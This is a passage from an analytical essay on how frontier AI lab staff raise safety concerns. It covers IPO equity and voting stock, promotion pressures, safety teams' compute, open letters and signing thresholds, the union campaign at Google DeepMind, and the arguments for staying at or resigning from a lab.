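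The share price can also move a long way without anyone issuing a warning. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and $88.30 on the second, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* that they had fallen below $83 by the following Tuesday. An employee who had planned to speak freely once she was rich might decide to wait for a recovery. Tangermann also reports that the founders filed to sell $1.96 billion of shares. That is almost exactly what their 23.6 million shares in the offering were worth at $83, so the sale doesn't look like a reaction to the fall.

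Anthropic also connects charitable giving to voting power. The co-founders say they will donate 80 percent of their equity, and employees have made pledges that the company will match, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of stock for employees other than the co-founders, which has no economic value and carries votes only on certain matters. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, these votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares that employees pledge to charity, and employees and founders together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

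An employee who pledges her shares therefore has less personal wealth at stake and gains some formal influence. She may still care about the share price, since it determines how much her chosen charity gets. The arrangement also gives the most votes to the people with the most shares to pledge, who will mainly be early employees. A recruit with serious doubts about a model but only two months of vested shares would get almost no votes.

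### Promotion, publication and the next job

A manager who resents an objection can do a lot of damage without dismissing anyone. Suppose the engineer expects a new grant of $1 million next year, and believes objecting creates a 10 percent chance that her manager will halve it. Her expected loss is $50,000, more than half of what she risks through dismissal. She would also find it very hard to prove that her objection was the reason for the smaller grant.

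Promotion criteria can discourage objections even when managers are fair. A researcher who raises a model's benchmark score can show the number to a promotion committee. Someone who persuades her team to spend another month on testing must explain a missed deadline, and usually can't prove that the delay prevented harm. The volunteers whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed at ordinary technology companies had similar trouble getting credit. A lab could compare the promotion rates of employees who had formally raised safety concerns with those of similar colleagues who had not.

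Published papers help protect researchers because other employers can judge the work. A researcher loses that protection when her employer blocks a paper. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in 2025, told colleagues that his team was struggling to combine rigorous research with the company's advocacy, according to Wired. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should talk about hard subjects but also had to take responsibility for the outcome, because it was the firm putting AI into the world. Both views are reasonable, but researchers who study the harm their employer's products do can't rely on being allowed to publish their findings.

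Speaking up can also affect whether other employers will hire someone. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined frauds at large American companies. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person claimed to have lost the job, quit under pressure or been given significantly different duties. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim part of the money the government recovers, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, but this is some of the best evidence that money affects whether people speak up. An AI researcher who warns about a legal but dangerous training run would get no such reward.

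Publicly criticising an AI company doesn't always hurt a researcher's career. Jan Leike joined Anthropic less than a month after he publicly criticised OpenAI's priorities in May 2024. A rival with a reputation for caution may welcome such a critic. It is likely to be warier of a researcher whose last employer accused them of mishandling secrets, because it has its own secrets to protect. OpenAI's public explanation could therefore do Korbak, Balesni and Wang more lasting harm than the loss of their jobs.

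### What safety teams get

Safety researchers need computing power for their experiments, and the executives whose decisions they may criticise control the supply. A researcher who will soon have to ask for more processors has a reason to be agreeable. Her colleagues can also judge from her computing budget how much the company values her work. The budget is better evidence than an announcement that safety is a priority, because the company can't use a safety team's processors to train or sell its next model.

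In July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The company made the unusually specific promise to dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort over four years. The promise did not cover computing power acquired later. If OpenAI's total had doubled every year, that fixed amount would have fallen from 20 percent of the total to 10 percent after one year and just over 1 percent after four.

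Six people told Fortune in May 2024 that the team never came close to getting the 20 percent of compute OpenAI had publicly promised, and that leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more processors. By then Sutskever and Leike had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The company said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research, which could in principle have been an improvement. But if these accounts are accurate, staff had seen OpenAI break a measurable promise and had good reason to doubt vaguer ones.

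In February 2026 OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which it had created in September 2024. Platformer reported that the company moved the team's six or seven members to other work, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist. This is weaker evidence about OpenAI's priorities because the team was small and mostly helped staff and the public understand the company's mission, so disbanding it had little effect on technical safety research.

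OpenAI dissolved two other teams with related duties, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Preparedness in August 2026, bringing the total to four in 27 months. A researcher might reasonably hesitate to join another such team, or to risk her standing by defending it. However, counting the people who work on safety and the computing power they actually use would give a better picture than counting teams, because a company can dissolve a team and do more of its work elsewhere, or keep a team but give it too few resources. By that measure, Anthropic's transfer of dozens of employees into safety work in 2026 is a fairly good sign, because those people could have been building products.

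### How money can free people to speak

Money can give staff a reason to keep quiet, but it can also make it easier to speak up. An Anthropic employee with $10 million in shares could sell $1 million worth on the first day, enough to live on for years even after tax. She could then tell the head of research that a launch is reckless without worrying about next month's rent, though she may resign quietly instead.

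Bargaining power can also free people to speak up. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The Verge reported that OpenAI gave special bonuses to about 1,000 researchers and engineers that summer. This is good evidence that employees with scarce skills can get more money, but the evidence that they can get a safer launch is mostly anecdotal, such as Amodei's story about what recruits told rival labs.

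Bargaining power is also uneven. Losing the engineer who keeps its largest training run working would probably hurt a lab more than losing an employee who wrote a risk memo. Safety staff who want to delay a launch may therefore gain more from persuading one such engineer than from collecting signatures from their own team.

Anthropic's listing will allow a test of whether wealth makes people speak more freely. Early in 2027, employees will be able to sell another 35 percent of their shares. If wealth has this effect, those who joined in 2023 or 2024 should start raising serious concerns more often, while those who joined in 2026, and have more left to vest, should change less. If both groups raise more concerns, the cause is probably something else, such as a worrying new model. The comparison would need to include people who left, or it would miss employees whose wealth let them quit instead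 of continuing to argue.

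## Open letters, staff coalitions and unions

Most lab staff have to consider how their employer will react, but they can make objecting safer by doing it together. A lab can fire one critic and carry on as before, but firing 300 at once might force it to stop a training run, and its rivals would gladly hire them. Managers also find it harder to attribute a worry to one person's temperament when 300 colleagues share it.

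The 300 have to find each other first, which pluralistic ignorance can make difficult. This occurs when many people in a group privately hold a view but wrongly think that few others do. Each person keeps quiet because they take the others' silence as disagreement. In a 1993 study, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students were less comfortable with drinking on campus than they thought the average student was.

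There seems to be no comparable study of a frontier lab. The lab researchers Field and colleagues interviewed said people at work regularly discussed the dangers of automating AI research, so staff probably know that many of their coworkers worry about AI in general. They may be much less sure how many would oppose a particular launch or army contract.

A public list of names corrects this mistake better than a private poll, because everyone who reads it knows that everyone else can read it too. Philosophers and economists call this common knowledge. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning that AI might cause human extinction. The organisers wrote alongside it that such concerns were difficult to voice, and that the statement was meant to create common knowledge of how many experts shared them.

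### Why one cautious person can stop a letter

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that whether a group acts can depend on who is willing to go second. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. He used a riot as his example, but the model applies equally well to signing an open letter.

Suppose 100 employees at a lab each have a threshold, the number of colleagues who must sign an open letter before they will. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 signs first, and the person with a threshold of 1 signs next. Those two names are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have signed.

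If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still sign, but nobody would be willing to be the second, so the letter would stay at one signature. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51. An observer comparing the two letters would think that the staff of the two labs disagreed strongly, although the only difference is one slightly more cautious person. The 99 people who didn't sign may draw the same wrong conclusion about each other, so a failed letter can itself produce pluralistic ignorance.

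Organisers can repair the chain by collecting names privately and publishing them only once enough people have signed. If they promise not to publish with fewer than 50 names, anyone with a threshold of 49 or less can sign safely, because the letter will appear with at least 49 other names or not at all. In the second lab, exactly 50 people have thresholds that low. Once their names are public, the person with a threshold of 50 joins, then the person with 51, and so on until the letter has 100 names. A minimum of three names would also have been enough in this example. The method requires people to trust the organisers with an unpublished list.

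Anonymous signing lowers thresholds because signers have less to fear if the company can't identify them. If it persuades one of the two people with a threshold of 2 to sign second, everyone else follows. But an anonymous signature reassures colleagues less, since they can't tell whether the signer is a respected team lead or a new recruit, or even exists.

In verified signing, the organisers check that each signer really works at the company, ideally without using a work email address, which the employer can read. Without such checks, false names are easy to add. When the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, called for a six-month pause in AI training in March 2023, early versions of its letter listed people who had not signed, such as Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

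British labour law already has a way to verify how many workers belong to a union without revealing their names. If an employer disputes the number, the official guidance, *Statutory Recognition*, provides for an official of the Central Arbitration Committee, the tribunal for union recognition, to compare the union's list with the employer's and report only the totals. Two unions seeking recognition at Google's British business likewise promise in Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* that Google will not learn who signed. An outside law firm could check the signatures on an open letter in the same way.

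### Google's military contracts

Later organisers look back to the 2018 campaign against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Google employees wrote to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the company's part in it and to promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About 4,000 people signed, by the usual count. Employees also asked pointed questions at company meetings and set up an online group to discuss protests, according to the legal scholar Kate Andrias in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*. Google at first defended the work as non-offensive, but within months announced it would not renew the contract.

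In early 2026, nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*. They urged their leaders to refuse what Anthropic was refusing, and argued that the government was relying on each company's fear that another would give in. Granovetter described the same problem among individuals. The letter was online by February 28, but OpenAI had accepted the Department of War's wording so quickly that the appeal had very little time to work.

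In April more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to turn down all classified work for the Pentagon. They said this was the "only way to guarantee" that people would not associate Google with harms such as lethal autonomous weapons, presumably because the company can't easily watch what happens on a classified network. Google made the deal anyway, letting the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*.

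Google staff asked for similar things in both petitions, but the company faced very different conditions each time. In 2018 the company could satisfy its staff by giving up one fairly small contract. By 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had all made comparable agreements with the military, so Google's managers could expect a rival to take any work they refused.

### Two letters from OpenAI

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later, employees published a letter telling the board to resign and bring him back, and warned that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees soon signed, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned within days, and the board got new members.

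The signers' threat to leave was credible because they had somewhere else to go and the company was worth little without them. They used this power to support their chief executive against the board whose job was to restrain him, so a strong collective voice doesn't necessarily favour caution. The number of signatures may also exaggerate how much they agreed. Once 700 people have signed, the 70 who haven't stand out, and some may sign only to avoid standing out.

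A much smaller letter followed in June 2024, when 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), according to The Spokesman-Review. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, create an anonymous process for reporting risks, support a culture of open criticism, and protect people who go public after other routes have failed. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, said several current OpenAI employees withheld their names because they feared retaliation, according to a New York Times article reprinted in the Star-Advertiser as *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance*. Lawrence Lessig, a prominent lawyer, worked for the group without pay.

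OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and said staff already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. Google declined to comment.

Some critics thought the signatories had wasted their chance. In *The Open Letter*, CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, criticized them for dwelling on nondisclosure agreements instead of warning people about bias, misinformation and loss of control. The signatories had written in their letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies responsible. People who aren't free to describe a danger can reasonably begin by asking for permission. But the critics were right about one weakness, because readers had no way to judge how serious the undisclosed concerns were.

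### *Pacing the Frontier*

The largest open letter from frontier lab staff appeared on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". An early copy of the site lists 1,171 names, and the total later reached 1,386. Korbak and colleagues counted 394 signatures from OpenAI employees, about 28 percent of that total.

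The letter's signatories asked only for the means to slow down if this proves necessary, though news reports called it a demand for a slowdown. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that this wording won it many supporters. People could sign without agreeing that the time to act had come or taking a view on whether AI might kill everyone. The organisers also chose the word "pacing", which Jasmine Wang had coined at OpenAI, over "pause" and "slowdown". In Granovetter's terms, a milder request lowers many people's thresholds for signing, but it also leaves readers less certain what the signatories want.

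Seventy-six signatories left personal comments on the site, and their opinions varied. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said that survival depended on coordinating to slow it. Laura Weidinger of Google compared AI with electricity and wanted people to introduce it deliberately. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and by then chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate.

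Two of the signatories' employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, expressed support within a day. OpenAI said it agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to government-led work, and Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement", according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply. OpenAI and Anthropic could give their support without changing anything themselves, because the signatories had addressed their request to the government.

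### When executives sign

Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed *Pacing the Frontier*. An employee who signs the same letter as her chief executive is hardly challenging him, and may even help him by showing that the company's caution is sincere.

Critics had made a similar complaint in 2023, when Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed the Center for AI Safety's warning. AIwire (2023) reports that the linguist Emily Bender called the list of signatories a "wall of shame" and said people should worry about the harm companies were already doing in the name of AI. In her view, executives who warn of a future catastrophe distract from their own conduct.

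However, an executive can want to slow down and still believe that doing so alone would only hand the lead to a rival. *Pacing the Frontier* gives this as the reason for turning to the government. Two people told the New York Times, in the article that The Irish Times republished, that companies also feared regulators would treat a private agreement to pause as a breach of competition law. Staff and executives could therefore sincerely ask for the same thing. A senior executive's signature may also encourage junior staff to sign, since a manager can hardly punish them for agreeing with the chief executive.

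The objection is more convincing when an executive signs and does nothing more. Schulman wrote that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Employees could ask the executives who signed what they have done about that, and how much money and staff time they have given it. A request that would require the company to give something up is a much better test of an executive's sincerity than one addressed to the US government.

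### Cheap signatures and silent colleagues

Signing a letter usually takes a minute and commits the signer to nothing. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who helped organise staff at Google DeepMind before resigning in October 2026, came to think petitions were not enough. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

The risk of signing varies a lot, however. OpenAI's staff risked their jobs in 2023, and those who signed anonymously in 2024 thought they could be punished just for being named. Organisers face a trade-off, because anything that makes signing safer also makes each signature weaker evidence of how strongly the person feels. A company deciding whether to give in will want to know how many of the 394 OpenAI signatories would refuse to work on a model they thought reckless, but the letter doesn't reveal that.

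A letter that is easy to sign can still be a useful first step because it shows organisers whom to approach about a harder commitment. Organisers could let people choose between several commitments, from agreeing with a statement to refusing particular work, and publish the number who made each one.

It is also hard to know how well signatories represent their colleagues. For four of these letters, the table compares the number of people who signed with the number who could have. The figures for Google's workforce are approximate and include many people who don't work on AI. The total for frontier labs comes from Wang's guess.

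| Letter | Signatories | Possible signatories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 | About 85,000 at Google | About 5% |
| Support for Altman, 2023 | More than 700 | About 770 at OpenAI | More than 90% |
| Classified work, April 2026 | More than 600 | About 190,000 at Google | About 0.3% |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | 1,386 | 14,000 to 17,000 at frontier labs | 8% to 10% |

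When 10 percent of staff sign an open letter, the share who agree with it could be 60 percent, if one in six of those who agree signed, or 12 percent, if five in six did. People who didn't sign may be frightened, indifferent or opposed, or they may not have seen the letter in time.

A warning about a dangerous model isn't wrong just because nine in ten employees didn't sign it, and the 2018 Google campaign succeeded with signatures from about 5 percent of the workforce. The level of support matters more when organisers claim to speak for the staff, or when managers dismiss them as a fringe. In those cases, a secret ballot of all employees would measure support better than any letter.

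### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

A standing organisation can check six months later whether a company kept its word, which the signatories of an open letter have no obvious way to do. In September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which had begun as an informal side project. Its stated aims are to create "stronger safeguards" and to help workers jointly "hold a company to its safety commitments", according to The Irish Times. Mishkin encouraged people thinking of leaving to consider "how to use your leverage in staying".

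The coalition's strength is hard to judge because the article gives no membership figure and describes no action against a particular company. Members at rival labs would also struggle to pool their evidence without revealing trade secrets. They could more easily compare whether each firm was following its published safety framework.

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees in the United States when they act together for "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no recognised union, though it excludes supervisors. The protection is strongest for complaints about pay and working conditions, and it may not cover employees who object only to the danger a product poses to the public. A coalition that wanted legal protection would therefore do well to connect its safety demands to its members' own working conditions, for example by asking for a right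 to refuse unsafe work.

### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

A recognised union can make an employer negotiate, which neither a letter nor a coalition can do. Few technology workers have one. In the United States, 3.7 percent of people in computer and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with about 10 percent in other occupations, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). The usual explanation, Andrias writes, is that technology workers are well paid and see themselves as professionals on the same side as management. But she cites recent research suggesting that their professional culture can also encourage collective action. People who chose the work because they thought technology would help society may feel betrayed when their employer uses it in weapons.

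Military work is the main grievance at Google DeepMind's London office. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) there voted 98 percent in favour of seeking recognition for the CWU and Unite. Their demands include an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military, an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. They also want Google to restore the pledge it dropped in February 2025 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that breaks international norms.

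Only union members took part in that vote. Google DeepMind told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize", which was accurate in that the staff as a whole had not yet been asked. Later in May, Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. The talks were initially set to last 20 working days, after which the unions could turn to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), according to Reuters (2026). On December 1, Steinhorn reported that a ballot of about 1,200 London employees was coming soon.

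Under the rules for applications since October 30, 2026, unions seeking recognition through the CAC go through roughly these steps:

1. They ask the employer in writing, and it has 10 working days to respond.
2. If the two sides can't agree, the unions apply to the CAC, which must be satisfied that at least 10 percent of the workers concerned are members. At DeepMind that would be 120 people.
3. If more than half the workers are members, the CAC may grant recognition without a ballot.
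4. Otherwise it can hold a ballot, which the unions win if most of those voting support them.

If 600 of the 1,200 employees voted, 301 votes would be enough to win. The older rules also required support from 40 percent of all workers, or 480 people. The unions still have a good reason to wait until they are confident of winning, because a defeat would prevent them from applying again for three years. Steinhorn's sources hope that more than half the office will vote. That turnout would make the result much better evidence of what staff think than any of the letters.

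Winning recognition would not give the unions a say over military contracts. The law entitles a recognised union to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that this does not cover business strategy or corporate governance. Management makes the same argument, according to Steinhorn. Google could still choose to negotiate about more. Of the ethical demands, an individual right to refuse a project seems the most likely to succeed, because it concerns what a particular employee has to do at work and Google could grant it without cancelling a contract.

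Staff could also withdraw their labour. Some at DeepMind have considered "research strikes", in which they would avoid work likely to improve core products such as Gemini. Liguori argues that companies can't do without the people who keep these systems running. She may well be right, but British law protects strikers only if the union has held a proper ballot and the dispute is mainly about matters such as pay, working conditions or the allocation of work. A strike aimed purely at a customer's use of Gemini could fail that test. Researchers who hold back their best ideas would be hard to catch, but managers might not notice the protest unless the group announced it.

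DeepMind's employees have already won concessions without union recognition. Liguori caused an outcry among staff when she revealed that her contract barred her from ever disparaging the company. Google assured them that it would not enforce the clause against people who had left, and changed the contracts of new recruits, Clubic reports. Current employees still want the clause removed from their contracts, since Google could withdraw its assurance more easily than it could change a contract. The publicity around Liguori's resignation probably did as much as the union to win these concessions.

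Other Google staff in Britain are at an earlier stage. In November 2026 Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, speak to employees across the country, according to Kelly (2026), *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*. The agreement covers about 7,000 people but not those at DeepMind, and Google said it had signed to comply with new employment law, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*, citing The Guardian. Prospect may now hold meetings in Google's offices and invite people to join, but it has no right to bargain for them.

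In the United States, workers can ask their employer for voluntary recognition or seek an election run by the National Labor Relations Board. At the Internet Archive, a digital library, more than 80 of 124 eligible workers signed up before asking for recognition, according to Engadget's *The Internet Archive's workers are unionizing*. They wanted better pay, benefits and career paths, which an employer has to discuss with a recognised union. The employer generally does not have to negotiate over what it makes or who buys it, so a union at OpenAI or Anthropic would face much the same limit as the one in London.

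## Staying inside or resigning

An employee who thinks her lab is taking reckless risks, and who can't change its plans through a petition or a union, has to decide whether to keep working there. Many people in this position stay. The argument for doing so usually rests on four claims:

1. The world is safer with a careful lab among the leaders than without one.
2. She makes her lab more careful.
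3. Whoever replaced her would do less good.
4. Her work doesn't speed up the race between labs by more than it helps.

Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, gave a short version of this argument in September 2026. Writing for himself, not the company, he said developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and have no method to robustly align it. He works at Anthropic because he hopes his research will make extinction less likely. Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, also stays. He wrote in a reply that appears in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one.

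Others shared the worry and left. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, dated November 26 and updated December 1, Shaya Zarkesh (2026) wrote that he quit Anthropic partly because he was no longer confident that its existence made the world better off. The table lists his reason with those of four others who resigned publicly. The last column is an inference from what each of them said.

| Who left | Job | When | Main reason given | What might have met the objection |
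|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team | May 2024 | Leaders put products ahead of safety | More people and computing power for safety |
| Mrinank Sharma | Led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team | February 2026 | People and companies struggle to act on their values | Unclear |
| Zoë Hitzig | Researcher at OpenAI | February 2026 | OpenAI's plans for advertising in ChatGPT | Other funding, or independent oversight of the ads |
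| Jacob Coxon | Trained new models at OpenAI, then Anthropic | September 2026 | Both labs are racing towards self-improving AI | An agreement to slow down |
| Shaya Zarkesh | Led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic | About August 2026 | Anthropic may be making the race worse | More trust in rivals, even at some cost to its lead |

OpenAI could have answered Hitzig's complaint by changing its plans for one product, but Coxon wanted an industry-wide slowdown, which Anthropic could not have delivered on its own. Leike went straight from OpenAI to Anthropic, so he had given up on OpenAI but not on working at a frontier lab. Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

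### Whether a careful lab makes the race safer

Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in 2024, thinks its founders were sincere and credits the company with publishing valuable alignment research, setting precedents for transparency, letting in outside evaluators and delaying its next big training run. Rivals and governments would probably have paid much less attention to a lab with mediocre models. OpenAI's decision to match Anthropic's pledge on evaluators is a good example of what a careful leading lab can achieve.

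He still finds it hard to justify the company's overall effect. He says Anthropic pushed the frontier forward itself, pressured OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI, and helped Chinese developers, who could train their models on Claude's outputs. He adds that Anthropic's hostility towards competitors and China has hindered cooperation.

A careful lab makes catastrophe less likely only if the benefit of its possibly winning the race outweighs the danger it adds by speeding the race up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless lab would cause a catastrophe 20 percent of the time if it built superintelligence first, and a careful lab 10 percent of the time. With only careless labs in the race, the risk is 20 percent. If a careful lab joins and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 15 percent. But its arrival may also make every lab hurry. If that adds 6 percentage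 points to the risk whoever wins, the total is 21 percent, slightly higher than if the careful lab had stayed out.

How much the careful lab reduces the risk depends heavily on how dangerous its rivals are. If their figure is 12 percent instead of 20, the careful lab cuts the risk by only 1 point, and a very mild rush would cancel that. Zarkesh argues that people at Anthropic have a motive to get this number wrong, because a more charitable view of OpenAI would make their own speed harder to defend. Coxon similarly told Axios that the concern about rivals sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Zarkesh wrote after Coxon's posts had become famous, so the two accounts may not be independent.

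People at every lab can tell themselves that theirs is the most careful. In *The Singularity Paradox*, Alberto jokes that xAI exists to stop Anthropic from winning, Anthropic to stop OpenAI, and OpenAI to stop DeepMind. This simplifies the history, but if the staff of all four labs think theirs is the most careful, at least three groups are wrong. thezvi also points out that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still be inadequate to the problem.

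The race argument supports staying now better than it supported founding another lab. Whatever Anthropic did to speed up the race, its rivals already have the models and the money, and they wouldn't slow to their 2021 pace if it closed tomorrow. In the example, if the careful lab is removed and the rush continues, the risk rises from 21 to 26 percent. Zarkesh seems to accept some of this. He thinks Anthropic is now extremely well placed to influence the industry for the better, and he asks his former colleagues to question their beliefs about rivals but doesn't ask them to resign.

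### Whether one employee makes the lab more careful

Even if Anthropic makes the world safer, a particular employee might not contribute to that. Leike was about as well placed as a safety researcher can be, since he led a team to which OpenAI had publicly promised a fifth of its computing power. But when he left, he said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time. Hitzig wrote in the New York Times that OpenAI seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer.

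Sharma led a research team at Anthropic and was less specific. He wrote in his letter, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*, that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He said this was true of himself and of society as well as of the company, so it isn't clear that he was accusing Anthropic of anything in particular. Zarkesh was more precise. He was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that risked letting Anthropic fall behind.

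If he is right, staff at such a lab may have a lot of influence over how it builds a model but very little over when. A safety researcher can still do useful work, such as designing a better monitor, and her managers will be glad to use it as long as it doesn't delay the launch. Coxon told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His evidence is limited, since he had been there only four months and worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), but he had no reason to flatter a company he was publicly criticising.

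An employee can check her influence by listing the decisions from the past year that would have gone differently without her. The list would include a test that her team added to the release process, but not a memo that everyone praised and nobody acted on.

She may also stay because she expects to make a difference later, for example if the lab is about to start a dangerous training run and she is one of the few people who could persuade its leaders to wait. This is reasonable, but she can always decide that the time to act has not yet come. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. Someone who compared each position only with the one before it might never have found a good moment to object. She could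 protect herself from this by writing down in advance what would make her resign and showing it to a friend outside the company.

### Who would take her place

People who work on making models more capable often say that someone else would do the job if they left. This may well be true of a post with hundreds of good applicants, but anyone who discounts the harm in their work for this reason must also discount the good they do by staying. If a replacement would do 90 percent as much to make the lab careful, an employee who stays can take credit for only the other 10 percent.

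The claim that a replacement would do less is most convincing for a safety researcher with rare skills, or for a senior person whose objections are taken seriously. Hubinger's successor, for example, might know as much about alignment but be unwilling to say publicly that the company has no plan. The claim is least convincing for a recent recruit to a large capabilities team, unless she speaks up in ways that her colleagues don't.

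What an employee would do after leaving also matters. Leike took his research from OpenAI to Anthropic, so the world still got most of its benefit. Sharma had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and he said he hoped to study poetry, according to Landymore in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. Safety research probably lost more when he left, though he was entitled to make that choice. Someone who moves to an outside evaluator or a government agency may do more good there than at the lab.

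Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) argues that Coxon should have stayed and pressed Anthropic from inside, unless the company was ignoring him completely. None of his seven posts mentions trying to do so. But a pretraining researcher in his fourth month would have had little power to change the company's strategy, and his resignation reached more than 100 million people. Raising his concerns on Slack probably wouldn't have had a comparable effect.

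### Whether her own work speeds the race

Coxon's job was to make models more capable. At Anthropic, Zarkesh first trained models to operate computers, and his team later built tools that other researchers used. An employee in a job like these would need to make the lab much more cautious to outweigh how much she speeds it up.

The balance looks better for someone like Marks, who works on safety, but even then it isn't entirely clear. Techniques that researchers developed to make models follow human wishes also made chatbots much easier to sell. Marks writes that developers' plan, insofar as they have one, is to make AIs good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's models. A lab following this plan needs more capable models to make progress on safety, so its safety staff have a reason to help build them.

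Coxon objected to this way of thinking in his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives in full in Turkish. He argued that people who try to rush alignment from inside the race should be extraordinarily confident that no better path exists. Those who stay could reply that he needs confidence too, because if cautious people leave and no agreement to slow down follows, less cautious people will finish the work.

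The computer scientist Cal Newport is much harsher about those who stay. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he says it is indefensible to keep building something that you think might kill everyone. He doubts that systems built on today's language models could become superintelligent by themselves. He sees the danger in one narrow type of agent, which has hacking tools and few safety checks and runs for days without supervision. He thinks the labs could stop developing such agents and lose almost none of their expected revenue.

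Newport gives no figures for that, and labs hope to sell agents that can work unsupervised for long periods, so the cost might be considerable. He also says Hubinger and Marks declared they had no interest in stopping. That is unfair to Marks, who wrote in the same post that many staff "desperately want to slow down" and that he had signed *Pacing the Frontier* for that reason. But Newport does point out that an employee who fears one kind of system can ask to work on something else without leaving the company.

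If the four claims for staying are independent, someone who is 80 percent sure of each should be only about 41 percent sure that all four are true. Her errors are probably linked, though, because a good salary, pleasant colleagues and a wish to think well of herself make each claim easier to believe. Zarkesh writes that he didn't see the full extent of his motivated reasoning until he had left. People who leave have motives too, because after giving up a job and perhaps a fortune, they would find it painful to conclude that they should have stayed.

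### Quiet exits, public exits and threats

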